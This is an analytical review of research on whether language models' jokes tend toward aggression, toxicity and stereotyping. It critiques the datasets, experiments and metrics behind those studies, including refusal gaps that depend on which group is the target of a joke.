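HaHackathon is a poor guide to how the offensiveness of jokes compares with that of serious texts, because the researchers chose its serious texts to make the competition harder. They took them from celebrities, film quotations, trivia accounts and organisations that represent groups often targeted by hate speech. It's also unclear whether raters judged the offensiveness of every text, as the 2021 paper reports, or skipped that question when they thought a text wasn't meant to be funny, as the 2022 paper reports. If the 2022 account is right, the offence scores of jokes and serious texts aren't strictly comparable.

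This distinction matters when looking for a humour direction in a model. If co-occurrence shapes a model's geometry as described earlier, a direction computed from good jokes minus bad jokes might point slightly away from offence, while one computed from jokes minus ordinary prose might point towards it. Researchers could reasonably call either one the humour direction, but they would reach opposite conclusions about how humour and offence overlap.

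### Half a million jokes from Reddit

Joke collections without offence ratings are much larger. *The rJokes Dataset* (Weller and Seppi, 2020) collects 573,335 jokes posted between 2008 and 2019 on r/Jokes, a Reddit forum that had 17 million members at the time. Each joke's upvote count is a rough measure of how funny readers found it. Half of the jokes received five or fewer upvotes, about a fifth received none, and the most popular received 136,353. Researchers still use the collection, for instance in *Jokes Aside* (2026), a study of double meanings.

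Plenty of the jokes are harmless. In one, a man dreams that he is a car's muffler and wakes up exhausted. But "Mexican" was among the three most mentioned names or groups every year from 2011 to 2015. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which draws 150 popular topical jokes from the forum, warns of "potentially unsavoury material". An automatic sentiment detector rated about 36% of the jokes as negative and as many as positive. One of the jokes it rated as negative is "Is there anything more annoying than an incomplete", so its ratings are a poor measure of aggression.

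The forum is a biased sample of human humour in at least three ways. Its members choose to read jokes from strangers, so it mostly lacks the friendly remarks that depend on knowing someone. Weller and Seppi claim only that the jokes represent this group of Reddit users. Upvotes also depend on how many people see a post, and the most popular joke of 2008 has fewer than 30 upvotes. The third bias may work in the opposite direction. The researchers discarded 463,707 posts, most of them because the user or a moderator had already deleted the text. If moderators removed the most abusive jokes, the collection understates how aggressive the forum was.

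The collection also contains only jokes, so it can't show whether jokes are more aggressive than other writing. Researchers studying this question have mainly used it as raw material. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025), for example, took 10,000 setups from it that a detector had classified as free of stereotypes and gave them to language models to complete.

### Evidence that classifiers use offence as a clue

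Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *This joke is [MASK]*, made an early attempt to find out whether a model had learned the link between humour and aggression. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018 that fills in missing words rather than writing whole texts, to tell jokes from serious texts. The texts came from HaHackathon, with a focus on jokes about gender. One version of the classifier had an extra output layer, the usual approach in fine-tuning. The other completed a sentence after each text with either "funny" or "normal", which the researchers call prompting.

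They then asked which training examples had most affected each decision. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this means retraining it once per example. Influence functions approximate the answer by calculating how the model's error on a test text would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(training example)

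Here *L* is the model's error on a text, and its gradient, ∇*L*, gives how much that error changes as each parameter changes. *H* describes how the average training error curves around the trained model, and its inverse converts a small change in a training example's weight into a change in the parameters. A training example has a large influence if giving it more weight would noticeably change the model's error on the test text.

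Li and colleagues identified the most influential training examples for 50 test texts. For the humorous texts, the top ten examples had an average offence score of 1.39 with fine-tuning and 1.02 with prompting, compared with 0.64 for all training examples. For the serious texts, the averages were 0.45 with fine-tuning and 0.22 with prompting. The researchers concluded that the models could rely on offence to recognise humour.

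The comparison with 0.64 is weaker than it looks, because that average includes serious texts, while the examples that help a model recognise a joke are likely to be jokes. If half of the training texts were jokes and the serious ones all scored zero for offence, the average joke would score 1.28. The fine-tuned model's influential examples would then be barely more offensive than ordinary jokes, and the prompted model's would be less offensive. The average for humorous training texts alone would have been a fairer baseline.

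Even if classifiers use offence as a clue to humour, a model that writes jokes needn't be offensive, because a feature can be strong evidence of humour and still be rare in jokes. Suppose that 2% of jokes contain a slur but only 0.1% of other texts do. A classifier that finds a slur should multiply its odds that the text is a joke by 20, but a model that used slurs as often as those jokes do would include one in only 1 joke out of 50.

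### How much aggression a model would learn from accurate data

None of these sources gives the most important figure, how much more often people insult someone when they make a message funny than when they leave it plain. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of ordinary complaints and 30% of funny ones mock the recipient. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would mock Mr Harlow in 30% of its funny rewrites. Its funny emails would be more aggressive on average than its plain ones, but most of them would not mock him.

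Imitation of human humour can explain a model's aggression only up to the rate found in people's own jokes. If people asked to make a set of complaints funnier mocked the recipient in 30% of cases, and a model given the same complaints did so in 90%, the difference would need a further explanation. Raters may have rewarded edgy jokes, for example, or the model's internal directions for humour and aggression may overlap. Llama 3's demeaning edits don't show whether a further explanation is needed, because there were no humorous edits by people to compare them with.

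From the human evidence, I would guess that accurate learning would produce a modest link between joking and aggression, and no general tendency for better jokes to be nastier. The link could well be stronger in complaints, where the writer is already annoyed with someone. But jokes don't need aggression. Friends joke with each other without making anyone a victim, and people say they do this more than they use humour to put others down. Researchers can also separate the two qualities when they choose jokes for experiments. In *Neural Correlates of Hostile Jokes*, 54 people rated hostile and non-hostile jokes for funniness and hostility on separate scales. A model that has learned human humour well should therefore be able to write the joke about the large stool, and to prefer it when the customer still needs Mr Harlow to send her the leg.

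## What happens when models are asked to be funny

If models did no more than imitate human jokes accurately, the link between joking and aggression in their writing would be modest. *Engagement Undermines Safety*, published in its final form in March 2026, is the largest attempt to measure this link in jokes that models write. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues generated about 15 million jokes with six models and concluded that harmful content is partly built into what the models have learned about humour. The jokes contained a lot of material that automatic detectors classified as toxic, but the evidence about its cause is much weaker.

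### Ten thousand unfinished jokes

Dogra and colleagues took jokes from r/Jokes, the Reddit forum described earlier, and used a classifier to find the ones that contained stereotypes. They removed the punchlines, ran the classifier again on the setups and sampled 10,000 setups that it labelled free of stereotypes. Any stereotype in a finished joke should then come from the punchline that the model adds.

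Six open models completed each setup five times: OLMo-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The prompt asked for a completion of under 50 words, "making the whole thing funny". In a second condition, the model also had to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, including Bob Newhart, Tina Fey and Don Rickles. The models produced 300,000 jokes without a persona and 15 million with one.

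Two small classifiers, one for toxicity and one for stereotypes, then scored each joke. An LLM judge also rated each joke on a three-point scale for toxicity (not toxic, mild or severe) and on a similar scale for stereotyping. The table gives the averages over the six models.

| Share of jokes | No persona | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, by classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, by LLM judge | 34.6% | 39.3% |
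| Stereotyped, by classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Stereotyped, by LLM judge | 57.8% | 58.7% |

The personas raised every average, but the effect varied by model. By the judge's count, toxicity rose from 28.5% to 41.0% in Mistral Small's jokes and by an average of about 3 percentage points in those of the other five models. Stereotyping fell slightly in OLMo-2 13B's jokes.

A persona effect would also be hard to interpret. Don Rickles was famous for insulting his audience, so a model that imitates him well ought to be rude. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the comedians relied on edgy material, and they base their main argument on the jokes the models wrote without a persona.

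### Two detectors, two answers

The classifier labelled 71% of the ordinary jokes toxic, and the judge labelled 35% toxic. The classifier also found the most toxicity in Mistral Small's jokes and the least in OLMo-2 13B's, while the judge found the reverse. Because the two detectors disagree this much, neither percentage can be a good estimate of how toxic the jokes were. The effect of personas is better supported, because both detectors show a rise in toxicity of about 5 points.

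Neither detector measures aggression itself. The toxicity classifier was trained on a collection of implicit hate speech, so it should be most sensitive to remarks about groups. It could easily flag a harmless joke that mentions a minority and miss the line about Mr Harlow's counting.

Results can be very different with another task and detector. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) describes a system that writes humorous picture captions, and checks them with Detoxify, a widely used detector that scores text from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including toxicity, insults and threats. The seven average scores added up to only 0.023, so the average for toxicity can't be higher than that, and at most 4.6% of the captions can have scored above 0.5 for toxicity. A model can therefore write thousands of humorous captions and rarely, if ever, set off a detector, at least when it is writing about a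 picture rather than finishing a joke from Reddit.

The Reddit setups may account for a lot of the difference. Dogra and colleagues removed setups that contained stereotypes but not those that were toxic, and the detectors scored the setup and punchline together. A setup about a murder or a drunken husband might get a joke flagged whatever punchline the model added. Running the toxicity detectors on the setups alone would show how much of the 71% was there before the models added anything.

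The choice of setups also makes the stereotyping figures hard to interpret. The classifier labelled 55% of the models' versions as stereotyped, compared with 100% of the original human versions, but the human jokes had been selected because they were stereotyped. The experiment therefore can't show whether models use stereotypes less than people do or exaggerate what they learned from people. Testing either would require asking a new group of people to finish the same setups.

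### Whether the more toxic jokes counted as funnier

To measure funniness, Dogra and colleagues trained a scorer on r/Jokes to predict the logarithm of a joke's upvotes. They took the highest-scoring of the five completions for each setup and compared the scores at different levels of toxicity. The average was 0.844 for jokes the judge rated not toxic, 0.863 for mildly toxic jokes and 0.900 for severely toxic ones. The average score rose similarly with stereotyping, from 0.834 to 0.891.

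These differences are small. If the logarithms are to base 10, as the size of the scorer's errors suggests, 0.844 corresponds to about six upvotes and 0.900 to about seven. The scorer's predictions correlate at only about 0.5 with real upvotes, so they account for roughly a quarter of the variation. The abstract reports gains of 10 to 21%, but the top of that range comes from the mildly toxic jokes of one model, Mistral Small. Its severely toxic jokes scored only about 4% higher than its non-toxic ones.

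The published paper adds that, because each setup has several completions, the comparison works like one between matched pairs and suggests that the stereotype itself causes the higher score. But the method as described keeps only the best completion for each setup, so the averages compare jokes with different setups. If setups about sex attract more upvotes and also tend to lead to toxic punchlines, toxic jokes would score higher even if toxicity made no joke funnier. A matched comparison would take setups with both a toxic and a harmless completion and compare the two completions' scores.

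The LLM judge also rated the jokes as "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious". It was lenient, and the published shares imply that it rated about 70% of the jokes "hilarious". The correlation between its ratings of humour and toxicity was 0.21, and between humour and stereotyping 0.10. A correlation of 0.21 means that one rating accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

Despite the correlation, ratings did not rise steadily with toxicity. The judge called 62% of non-toxic jokes hilarious, compared with 91% of mildly toxic jokes and 83% of severely toxic ones. Benign violation theory would predict something like this. About 25% of the jokes rated "not funny" were toxic, compared with 12% of those rated "amusing" and 42% of those rated "hilarious".

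Sorting the jokes by type of stereotype weakens the case further. For OLMo-2 13B, Dogra and colleagues report the share of all jokes that fell into each combination of stereotype type and humour label. The judge labelled most jokes of every type hilarious, including those with stereotypes about gender and profession, which the paper notes were much more often hilarious than not funny. Based on the published shares, 68% of jokes with a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion were labelled hilarious, compared with 76% of the rest.

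The upvote scorer rated jokes with gender stereotypes highest, at an average of 0.780, and jokes with racial stereotypes lowest, at 0.612. Jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it averaged 0.746, about the same as jokes with religious stereotypes. Perhaps the scorer has mainly learned that Reddit users enjoy jokes about gender and religion.

Both measures of funniness are models of particular tastes, which may not be widely shared. The human raters in HaHackathon found offensive jokes slightly less funny, with a correlation of −0.16. That figure is for jokes written by people, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.21. Still, a developer who trains a chatbot to score well with an LLM judge could give it a preference for toxic jokes that most readers don't share. Dogra and colleagues describe a "bias amplification loop", in which models write harmful jokes and automatic evaluators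 reward them. Their results weakly support the claim about evaluators, but demonstrating a loop would require training a model on the evaluators' scores and checking whether its jokes became more toxic.

### What people thought of the satire

To check against human judgements of humour, Dogra and colleagues used headlines from earlier work by Horvitz and colleagues. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct had rewritten serious headlines as satire, and people had rated whether the results were funny. Dogra and colleagues then had an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rate them for toxicity and stereotyping.

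Stereotyping rose from 9 to 18% for both GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Instruct, and from 9 to 14% for GPT-4. Toxicity rose from 82 to 89% for GPT-3.5 and from 82 to 86% for GPT-4, but fell from 83 to 78% for Mistral-Instruct.

The main concern is that the judge rated 82% of the serious headlines toxic before any model had tried to be funny. The ratings may have reflected grim subjects, such as wars and crimes, rather than toxic writing. A rate that high also left little room for an increase.

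The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with samples of 82 headlines for GPT-3.5, 94 for GPT-4 and 99 for Mistral-Instruct. If those sizes are right, the changes in toxicity amount to six more toxic headlines for GPT-3.5, four more for GPT-4 and five fewer for Mistral-Instruct.

The next table compares the satirical headlines that people found funny with those they didn't. The counts in its second column are worked out from the percentages.

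| Model | Found funny | Toxic: funny / not funny | Stereotyped: funny / not funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44 of 82 | 86% / 92% | 20% / 16% |
| GPT-4 | 39 of 94 | 87% / 85% | 21% / 9% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 34 of 99 | 79% / 77% | 24% / 15% |

Across the three models, the judge labelled 85% of the funny headlines and 84% of the unfunny ones toxic. The human ratings therefore show no link between funniness and toxicity, but the judge labelled so many headlines toxic that a link would have been hard to detect. For stereotyping, the figures are 21% of the funny headlines and 13% of the unfunny ones. If stereotypes made no difference to funniness, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one sample in 13. The gap is suggestive and runs in the same direction for all three models, but it depends on a handful of headlines.

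### Asking for a joke that isn't offensive

In the test most relevant to the customer with the broken desk, Dogra and colleagues gave the same setups to two of the models with the instruction "Complete the joke without being offensive". Toxicity fell only slightly, from 48.2 to 46.3% for OLMo-2 13B and from 27.1 to 26.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Stereotyping fell further, from 60.9 to 51.6% for OLMo-2 and from 60.9 to 43.9% for Mistral.

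They infer that harmful humour is partly "structurally embedded in the learned humor distribution", and that for many setups the model has no likely way to be funny without being toxic. This is close to claiming that humour and toxicity are entangled in the text. If that were right, asking the model for jokes that aren't toxic would do little.

A more mundane explanation is that some setups may be toxic by themselves, in which case no instruction about the punchline can make the joke clean. If, for illustration, the judge would flag 40% of the setups alone, punchlines would be responsible for only 8.2 of the 48.2 points for OLMo-2 13B, and a fall of 1.9 points would remove almost a quarter of what the model could control. The same explanation accounts for the larger fall in stereotyping. The researchers had already removed stereotyped setups, so most of the stereotyping presumably came from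 the punchlines, which the instruction could affect.

The baselines also differ between experiments. In the main experiment, the judge found that 33.3% of the jokes Ministral 8B wrote without a persona were toxic. In this test, the baseline for what appears to be the same model is 27.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Because the baselines differ by about 6 points, a drop of 1 point means little.

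Even if the results are taken at face value, more than half of the completions by OLMo-2 13B and almost three quarters of those by the Mistral model were not toxic. Some of these may not have been jokes at all, and the comparison includes no ratings of funniness, so it can't show whether the harmless completions were less funny than the toxic ones. Such ratings would bear most directly on entanglement, because if the inoffensive jokes were as funny as the others, humour and offence would be separable in practice.

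Dogra and colleagues have another argument for their inference, based on how predictable the punchlines were. They calculated the average surprisal of each punchline, which for *n* tokens is

*S* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(token | setup and earlier tokens)

Low surprisal means that the model considered the words likely. The researchers had expected safety training to make harmful punchlines less likely. For the three OLMo-2 models, surprisal instead fell slightly as stereotyping increased, from 2.83 to 2.76. They take this to mean that such punchlines are part of what those models have learned to expect from a joke.

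For the other three models, surprisal rose with stereotyping, from 2.65 to 2.75. Toxic punchlines were also more surprising on average, at 3.19 for mild toxicity and 2.81 for severe toxicity, compared with 2.63 for harmless ones. If surprisal was calculated with natural logarithms, those figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 4%, 6% and 7%. So the evidence that harmful content is more predictable is limited to stereotypes in one family of models, and the toxicity results suggest the opposite.

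The preprint of *Engagement Undermines Safety* describes the calculation as using only the setup followed by the punchline. If the request to be funny was missing, the figures measure how well the punchline continues the setup, and a stereotype might continue a sad story equally well. The published paper acknowledges that stereotypes are often predictable in ordinary language and suggests repeating the analysis on text that isn't meant to be funny.

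Even if a cleaner experiment confirmed that models struggle to be funny without being toxic, the jokes alone couldn't show why. "Embedded in the learned humor distribution" could mean that models imitate aggressive human humour or that their internal directions for humour and toxicity overlap. Small models also sometimes ignore instructions unrelated to humour, so a fair test would include a constraint such as "without mentioning animals" and measure how often they obey it.

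### Comparing a funny version with a plain one

The joke prompts in these experiments all request humour, so they can show that some jokes are more toxic than others, but not that requesting humour makes a text more toxic than a neutral request would. Adding a neutral prompt wouldn't entirely fix this, because a setup such as "A man walks into a bar" already invites a joke, so ordinary messages are better material. Jones and colleagues used the right structure when they compared humorous and plain edits on Llama 3.

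Tests of more recent models have mostly had other aims. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 prompts from Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers. People rated the answers for novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy and overall funniness, but not for hostility. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks models by how funny an LLM judges their output to be. Its ethics statement says that the line between humour and offence depends heavily on the audience, and leaves content moderation to whoever uses the method. A model could therefore rank higher by being crueller if the LLM judged crueller jokes to be funnier.

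The closest thing to a before-and-after test is *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni, *Scientific Reports*, 2025), which studied pictures. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a funnier version of a picture of a white man driving a car, and it had turned him into an obese man with oversized glasses. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, they followed this up by having two research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis enter 150 prompts about human activities, then ask for a funnier version of each picture. The assistants did this twice, producing 600 images.

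The funnier pictures contained more older people, people with high body weight and people with visual impairments, often as caricatures. They contained fewer women and members of racial minorities. Saumure had expected the opposite for race and gender. He attributes the results to developers having corrected, perhaps overcorrected, for bias against the groups that attract the most political attention while neglecting the others.

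Asking for humour made some of these groups more common and others less common. A general increase in stereotyping would have made them all more common, so the effect must depend on the group. One possible reason is safety training. Another is that big glasses and a big stomach are easy ways to make a drawing look silly, whereas most visual jokes don't require changing anybody's race.

However, the original pictures limit what can be concluded from this result. According to PsyPost, none of them showed anyone with high body weight, so the figure for that group could only go up. Women appeared in about 10% of them. The experiment also lacked a neutral edit, such as asking for another version of the same picture, to show how much the people change when nobody mentions humour.

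ChatGPT wrote a description of each picture, and DALL-E, a separate image generator, drew it. The researchers compared the descriptions with the images and found that the stereotypes that appeared when ChatGPT was asked for something funnier came mainly from DALL-E. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ChatGPT's own concept of humour.

### Who tells the joke and who is its target

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that models distinguish between targets. The researchers wrote 80 templates for requests such as a one-liner in which one kind of person mocks another's appearance. Some requests were friendly and some openly malicious. They filled the templates with pairs drawn from 33 identities, swapped the speaker and target, and sent 48,400 requests to five models. GPT-4o classified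 each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers checked its classifications against those of another model and human annotators.

Their main measure is the gap between the refusal rates in the two directions:

gap = |*R*(A jokes about B) − *R*(B jokes about A)|

The table shows the gap in percentage points for four of the pairs. In every pair, models were more likely to refuse the joke in the direction given, except that Grok 4 showed no difference for fat and thin people.

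| Direction refused more often | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| White person about Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Thin person about fat person | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Software engineer about janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

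These pairs have the largest gaps in their categories, so they exaggerate the typical difference. But models were consistently more willing to help people mock those with more power (which comedians call punching up) than those with less (punching down). Kim and colleagues included Grok because its developer advertises fewer restrictions, and its small gaps suggest that safety training creates much of the asymmetry. However, any model that seldom refuses will tend to have small gaps, and Grok still had a 25-point gap for race.

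One could defend the asymmetry on the grounds that mocking the poor does more harm than mocking the rich. Kim and colleagues accept that the same words can mean different things from different speakers, but they object that the models react to the identity labels and pay too little attention to the request. They think models should refuse malicious jokes and write harmless ones, regardless of who is mocking whom.

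Because many of these requests asked for mockery outright, the refusal rates don't show how often a model adds it without being asked. They do suggest that a model's restraint depends on the target. Mr Harlow runs a furniture shop and has annoyed a customer, so he probably falls outside the groups that safety training protects most. An experiment that looked only for jokes about minorities could find a model polite and miss its mockery of people like him.

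The refusals are also weak evidence that models can separate humour from attack. When a Black speaker wanted a joke about a white target, GPT-4o often substituted a different joke, and Kim and colleagues put the share of these substitutions at 47.5%. The model still told a joke but left out the mockery, even though the user had asked for both. Nobody rated how funny the substitutes were, so they may have been feeble.

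### Judging aggression in a joke

Kim and colleagues also tested how models interpret jokes, this time with aggression as an explicit category. They took 400 jokes that mention no identity, 100 for each of the four humour styles, and presented each as something one person says to another. The models had to choose the style that best described the speaker's intention. They called 37.3% of the jokes aggressive when an able-bodied person told them to a physically disabled person, and 19.8% of the same jokes aggressive when the speaker and listener were swapped. By the original collection's labels, 25% of the jokes were aggressive.

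Swapping thin and fat speakers had a similar effect, with 41.6% aggressive in one direction and 24.7% in the other. The speaker's and listener's identities mattered even when the joke was about a third group. When a white speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models inferred malicious intent 73.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% when the Black person was speaking. The models could answer "uncertain" but rarely did.

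In a related experiment, the models replied in character as the listener, and GPT-4o scored how well each reply received the joke, from 1 to 5. For jokes by a speaker from a more privileged group, GPT-4o's own replies averaged 3.9 between friends and 3.0 when a subordinate joked with a boss. Kant and Norman's point about social distance suggests that human listeners may well respond the same way.

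All of this makes it harder to use an LLM judge to measure aggression in funny text. Models also seem to have particular trouble with offensive jokes. *Not All Jokes Land* (2025) asked several models to rate how appropriate jokes were for a workplace, and they scored poorly on the "offensive" category, which the paper attributes to missed cultural and national references. The model it analysed in most detail, Llama 3.2 1B, is small, so larger judges may do better.

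The effect of identity is harder to deal with, because it can change a score even when the text stays the same. A researcher might want to know whether a funnier version of the desk email is more aggressive than a plain one. If only the funnier version mentions that Mr Harlow is elderly or works in the warehouse, the judge may rate it as more aggressive for that reason alone. Both versions should give the judge the same information about who is writing to whom, and some of the ratings should come from people in Mr Harlow's position.

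## Side effects of other style instructions

Researchers have found many cases where style instructions such as "be concise" or "be more formal" also change qualities that nobody mentioned. The aggression in funny rewrites may therefore be one case of a general weakness, with no need for a theory specific to jokes. Researchers have had more trouble explaining these changes than finding them, because nearly all the evidence comes from finished texts.

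### Twelve style words

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, first surveyed 127 papers on chatbots to find which style words researchers put in their prompts. They kept the words that appeared in at least five papers and merged near-synonyms, which left twelve: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. "Humorous" was left out because it appeared in only four papers. Aggression isn't on the list either, though a loss of politeness is close to it.

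They then took 200 opening messages, half of them requests people had sent to chatbots and half from everyday dialogues. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B each replied to every opening five times for each style word, with an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response", and once with no style word. That makes 61 replies per opening, or 12,200 for each model. The published dataset, CASSE, also has 12,200 messages, although three models should have produced three times as many.

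An LLM judge (Qwen3 8B again) compared each styled reply with the neutral reply to the same opening. For each of the twelve qualities, such as conciseness and expertise, it had to choose the reply that showed more of that quality, with no ties allowed. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the styled replies won, and 50% means that the instruction made no difference to that quality. The 144 win rates form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each instruction and a column for each quality.

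The "concise" row and "expert" column show how often the judge thought a concise reply more expert than a neutral one. Each model wrote five concise replies to each of 200 openings, which gives 1,000 comparisons per model. Averaged over the three models, the judge chose the concise reply in 25.6% of comparisons and the neutral reply in the other 74.4%, although nobody had asked the models to sound less knowledgeable. As with Llama 3's "demeaning" edits, these percentages don't show how large the difference was.

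Concise replies did even worse on helpfulness, at 23.2%. Other instructions had less predictable effects. Replies written under an instruction to be empathetic won 57.6% of the comparisons on impartiality, but those written under an instruction to be impartial won only 40.1% on empathy. Similarly, "expert" made replies seem more efficient (66.0%), but "efficient" made them seem less expert (Cho and colleagues give both 34.6% and 37.8%). Overlap could contribute to these opposite effects, but it can't explain them alone, just as it can't alone explain those that Ong and colleagues found with steering.

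Side effects were generally larger in everyday dialogue, where a model has more freedom in how to reply, than in practical requests. GPT-5-mini's replies to practical requests changed little, whatever the style word, while Qwen3's replies changed a lot in both kinds of conversation.

### Naming the quality to keep

A customer who knows that a funny rewrite may turn out rude can ask for one that is funny and polite. Cho and colleagues tested this fix on five pairs of qualities, chosen because asking for the first strongly and unexpectedly reduced the second. The table shows win rates against neutral replies, with an instruction for only the first quality and with an instruction for both.

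| Pair | Model | First quality: alone → both named | Second quality: alone → both named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | Llama 3 | 0.812 → 0.482 | 0.281 → 0.709 |
| Efficient, helpful | Llama 3 | 0.532 → 0.394 | 0.291 → 0.945 |
| Curious, empathetic | Llama 3 | 0.822 → 0.934 | 0.438 → 0.878 |
| Engaging, impartial | Qwen3 | 0.982 → 0.990 | 0.304 → 0.484 |
| Polite, efficient | Qwen3 | 0.697 → 0.983 | 0.440 → 0.641 |

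For the first pair, adding expertise to the prompt restored it, but Llama 3's replies were then no more concise than neutral ones. When the prompt asked only for expertise, the win rates were 0.709 for expertise and 0.479 for concision, practically the same as when it asked for both. The replies therefore seem to reflect only the request for expertise, rather than a compromise between the two. The side effects persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the two words, so the order wasn't responsible.

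Steering did no better. With a vector for expertise, Llama 3's win rate was 0.660 for expertise but only 0.367 for concision. According to the paper's main text, the prompt still included the instruction to be concise, but the pseudocode omits it. If the pseudocode is right, the low concision score isn't a side effect of the steering, because the prompt had no instruction to be concise.

The other three repairs did not weaken the quality originally requested. Asking for empathy as well made Llama 3's curious replies both more empathetic and more curious. Asking for efficiency made Qwen3's polite replies more efficient and more polite. Its engaging replies stayed engaging when the prompt also asked for impartiality, though they only became about as impartial as neutral ones. In these pairs, the models lost the second quality by default, but one extra word in the prompt could change that. Asking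 for "funny and polite" replies might work equally well, although the instruction to finish jokes without being offensive did little to reduce their toxicity.

In the pseudocode for both repairs, the prompt begins with "You are a helpful assistant", which the original style prompts lacked. That phrase could have improved the replies in several ways at once. This would help explain why helpfulness reached 0.945 with both styles named and 0.941 with steering, compared with 0.599 for an instruction to be helpful by itself.

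### Asking for a set amount of humour

Humour is one of the qualities tested by Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They asked for it at five levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (the maximum), and checked whether the resulting texts came out in the right order. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts two at a time, seeing each pair in both orders, and its choices gave a ranking from least to most funny. Spearman's rank correlation then measured how well that ranking matched the requested one. For five texts it is

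ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 20

where *d* is the difference between a text's requested and judged positions. A perfect order scores 1. Swapping two neighbouring texts gives 0.9. If the text meant to have no humour comes out second funniest and the others keep their order, the score is 0.4.

In a second condition, the prompt also specified a level of persuasiveness, which was either the same for all five texts or drawn at random for each. The table shows the average correlation for humour over 75 story openings.

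| Model | Humour only | Persuasiveness fixed | Persuasiveness random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Llama lost most of its control over humour, while Qwen lost hardly any. Qwen's small drop with fixed persuasiveness was not statistically significant in stories (*p* = 0.15). Qwen's control of persuasiveness fell more when the prompt also specified humour, from 0.93 to 0.85, and Gemma's fell from 0.97 to 0.69. The title therefore describes some of these models much better than others.

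The fixed condition helps test whether overlap between concepts explains the loss of control. If persuasiveness and humour had overlapping directions, asking for persuasiveness would also make a text more or less humorous. Giving all five texts the same level of persuasiveness would then shift their humour by about the same amount and keep them in order. Only random levels should change their order. Llama's correlation fell by 0.45 when the second level was fixed and by only another 0.03 when it was random. A simple overlap can't explain most of that loss, unless the shift pushed all the texts so close to one extreme that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Gemma's correlation fell by 0.14 and then by another 0.07, which leaves more room for interference.

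In all three tasks (writing stories, writing arguments and turning structured data into prose), Llama's control of humour was worst when the prompt set persuasiveness to level 0, the lowest. In stories, the correlation for humour was 0.24 at level 0 and 0.47 at level 4. If being persuasive interfered with being funny, control should have been worst at the highest level. Llama may simply have had trouble following two numerical instructions at once. Its control also fell for pairs of styles that didn't include humour. For formality in arguments, for instance, it fell from 0.92 to 0.56 once the prompt also specified assertiveness. Labroo and colleagues did not test a second instruction unrelated to style, such as a required number of paragraphs, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from having two instructions.

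They say that their method doesn't test what happens inside a model. It compares requests with finished texts, and they call the question of internal entanglement "orthogonal" to their requirement that a model should deliver the levels a user asks for. A fall in the correlation shows that humour followed the request less closely. It doesn't show a change in a quality the user hadn't mentioned, which is the side effect that matters to the customer with the broken desk.

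### Separating the wrong amount from the wrong change

Besides causing side effects, a rewrite can change the requested quality by the wrong amount. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscalibration and gives a separate formula for each kind of error. The paper scores every text from 0 to 1 on several qualities and treats the scores as the coordinates of a point. These coordinates describe the text, not the model's activations.

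Let *s* be the source text, *t* the target the user has in mind and *r* the rewrite. The error is *e* = *t* − *r*, and *u* is a vector of length 1 that points from *s* towards *t*. Then

steering error = ‖*e*‖

miscalibration = |*e · u*| / ‖*t* − *s*‖

orthogonality = ‖*e* − (*e · u*)*u*‖ / ‖*r* − *s*‖

Miscalibration is the error along the requested line, as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that line, as a fraction of the distance the text moved. Orthogonality is 0 when the text moves straight along the line and 1 when it moves entirely sideways.

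Suppose the customer's draft scores 0.2 for humour and 0.1 for aggression, and she wants 0.6 for humour with no change in aggression. The model returns an email that scores 0.5 on both. The difference between the requested and actual scores is (0.1, −0.4), so the steering error is about 0.41. The email falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase in humour, which gives a miscalibration of 0.25. The scores moved 0.3 in humour and 0.4 in aggression, a total distance of 0.5, so the orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. An email that scored 0.5 for humour and 0.1 for aggression would have the same miscalibration but an orthogonality of 0.

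Orthogonality depends on the direction of a change, not its size. If the model had barely edited the draft, raising humour by 0.03 and aggression by 0.04, orthogonality would still be 0.8, though Mr Harlow would hardly notice. Someone who wants to know how rude the email became also needs the change in aggression.

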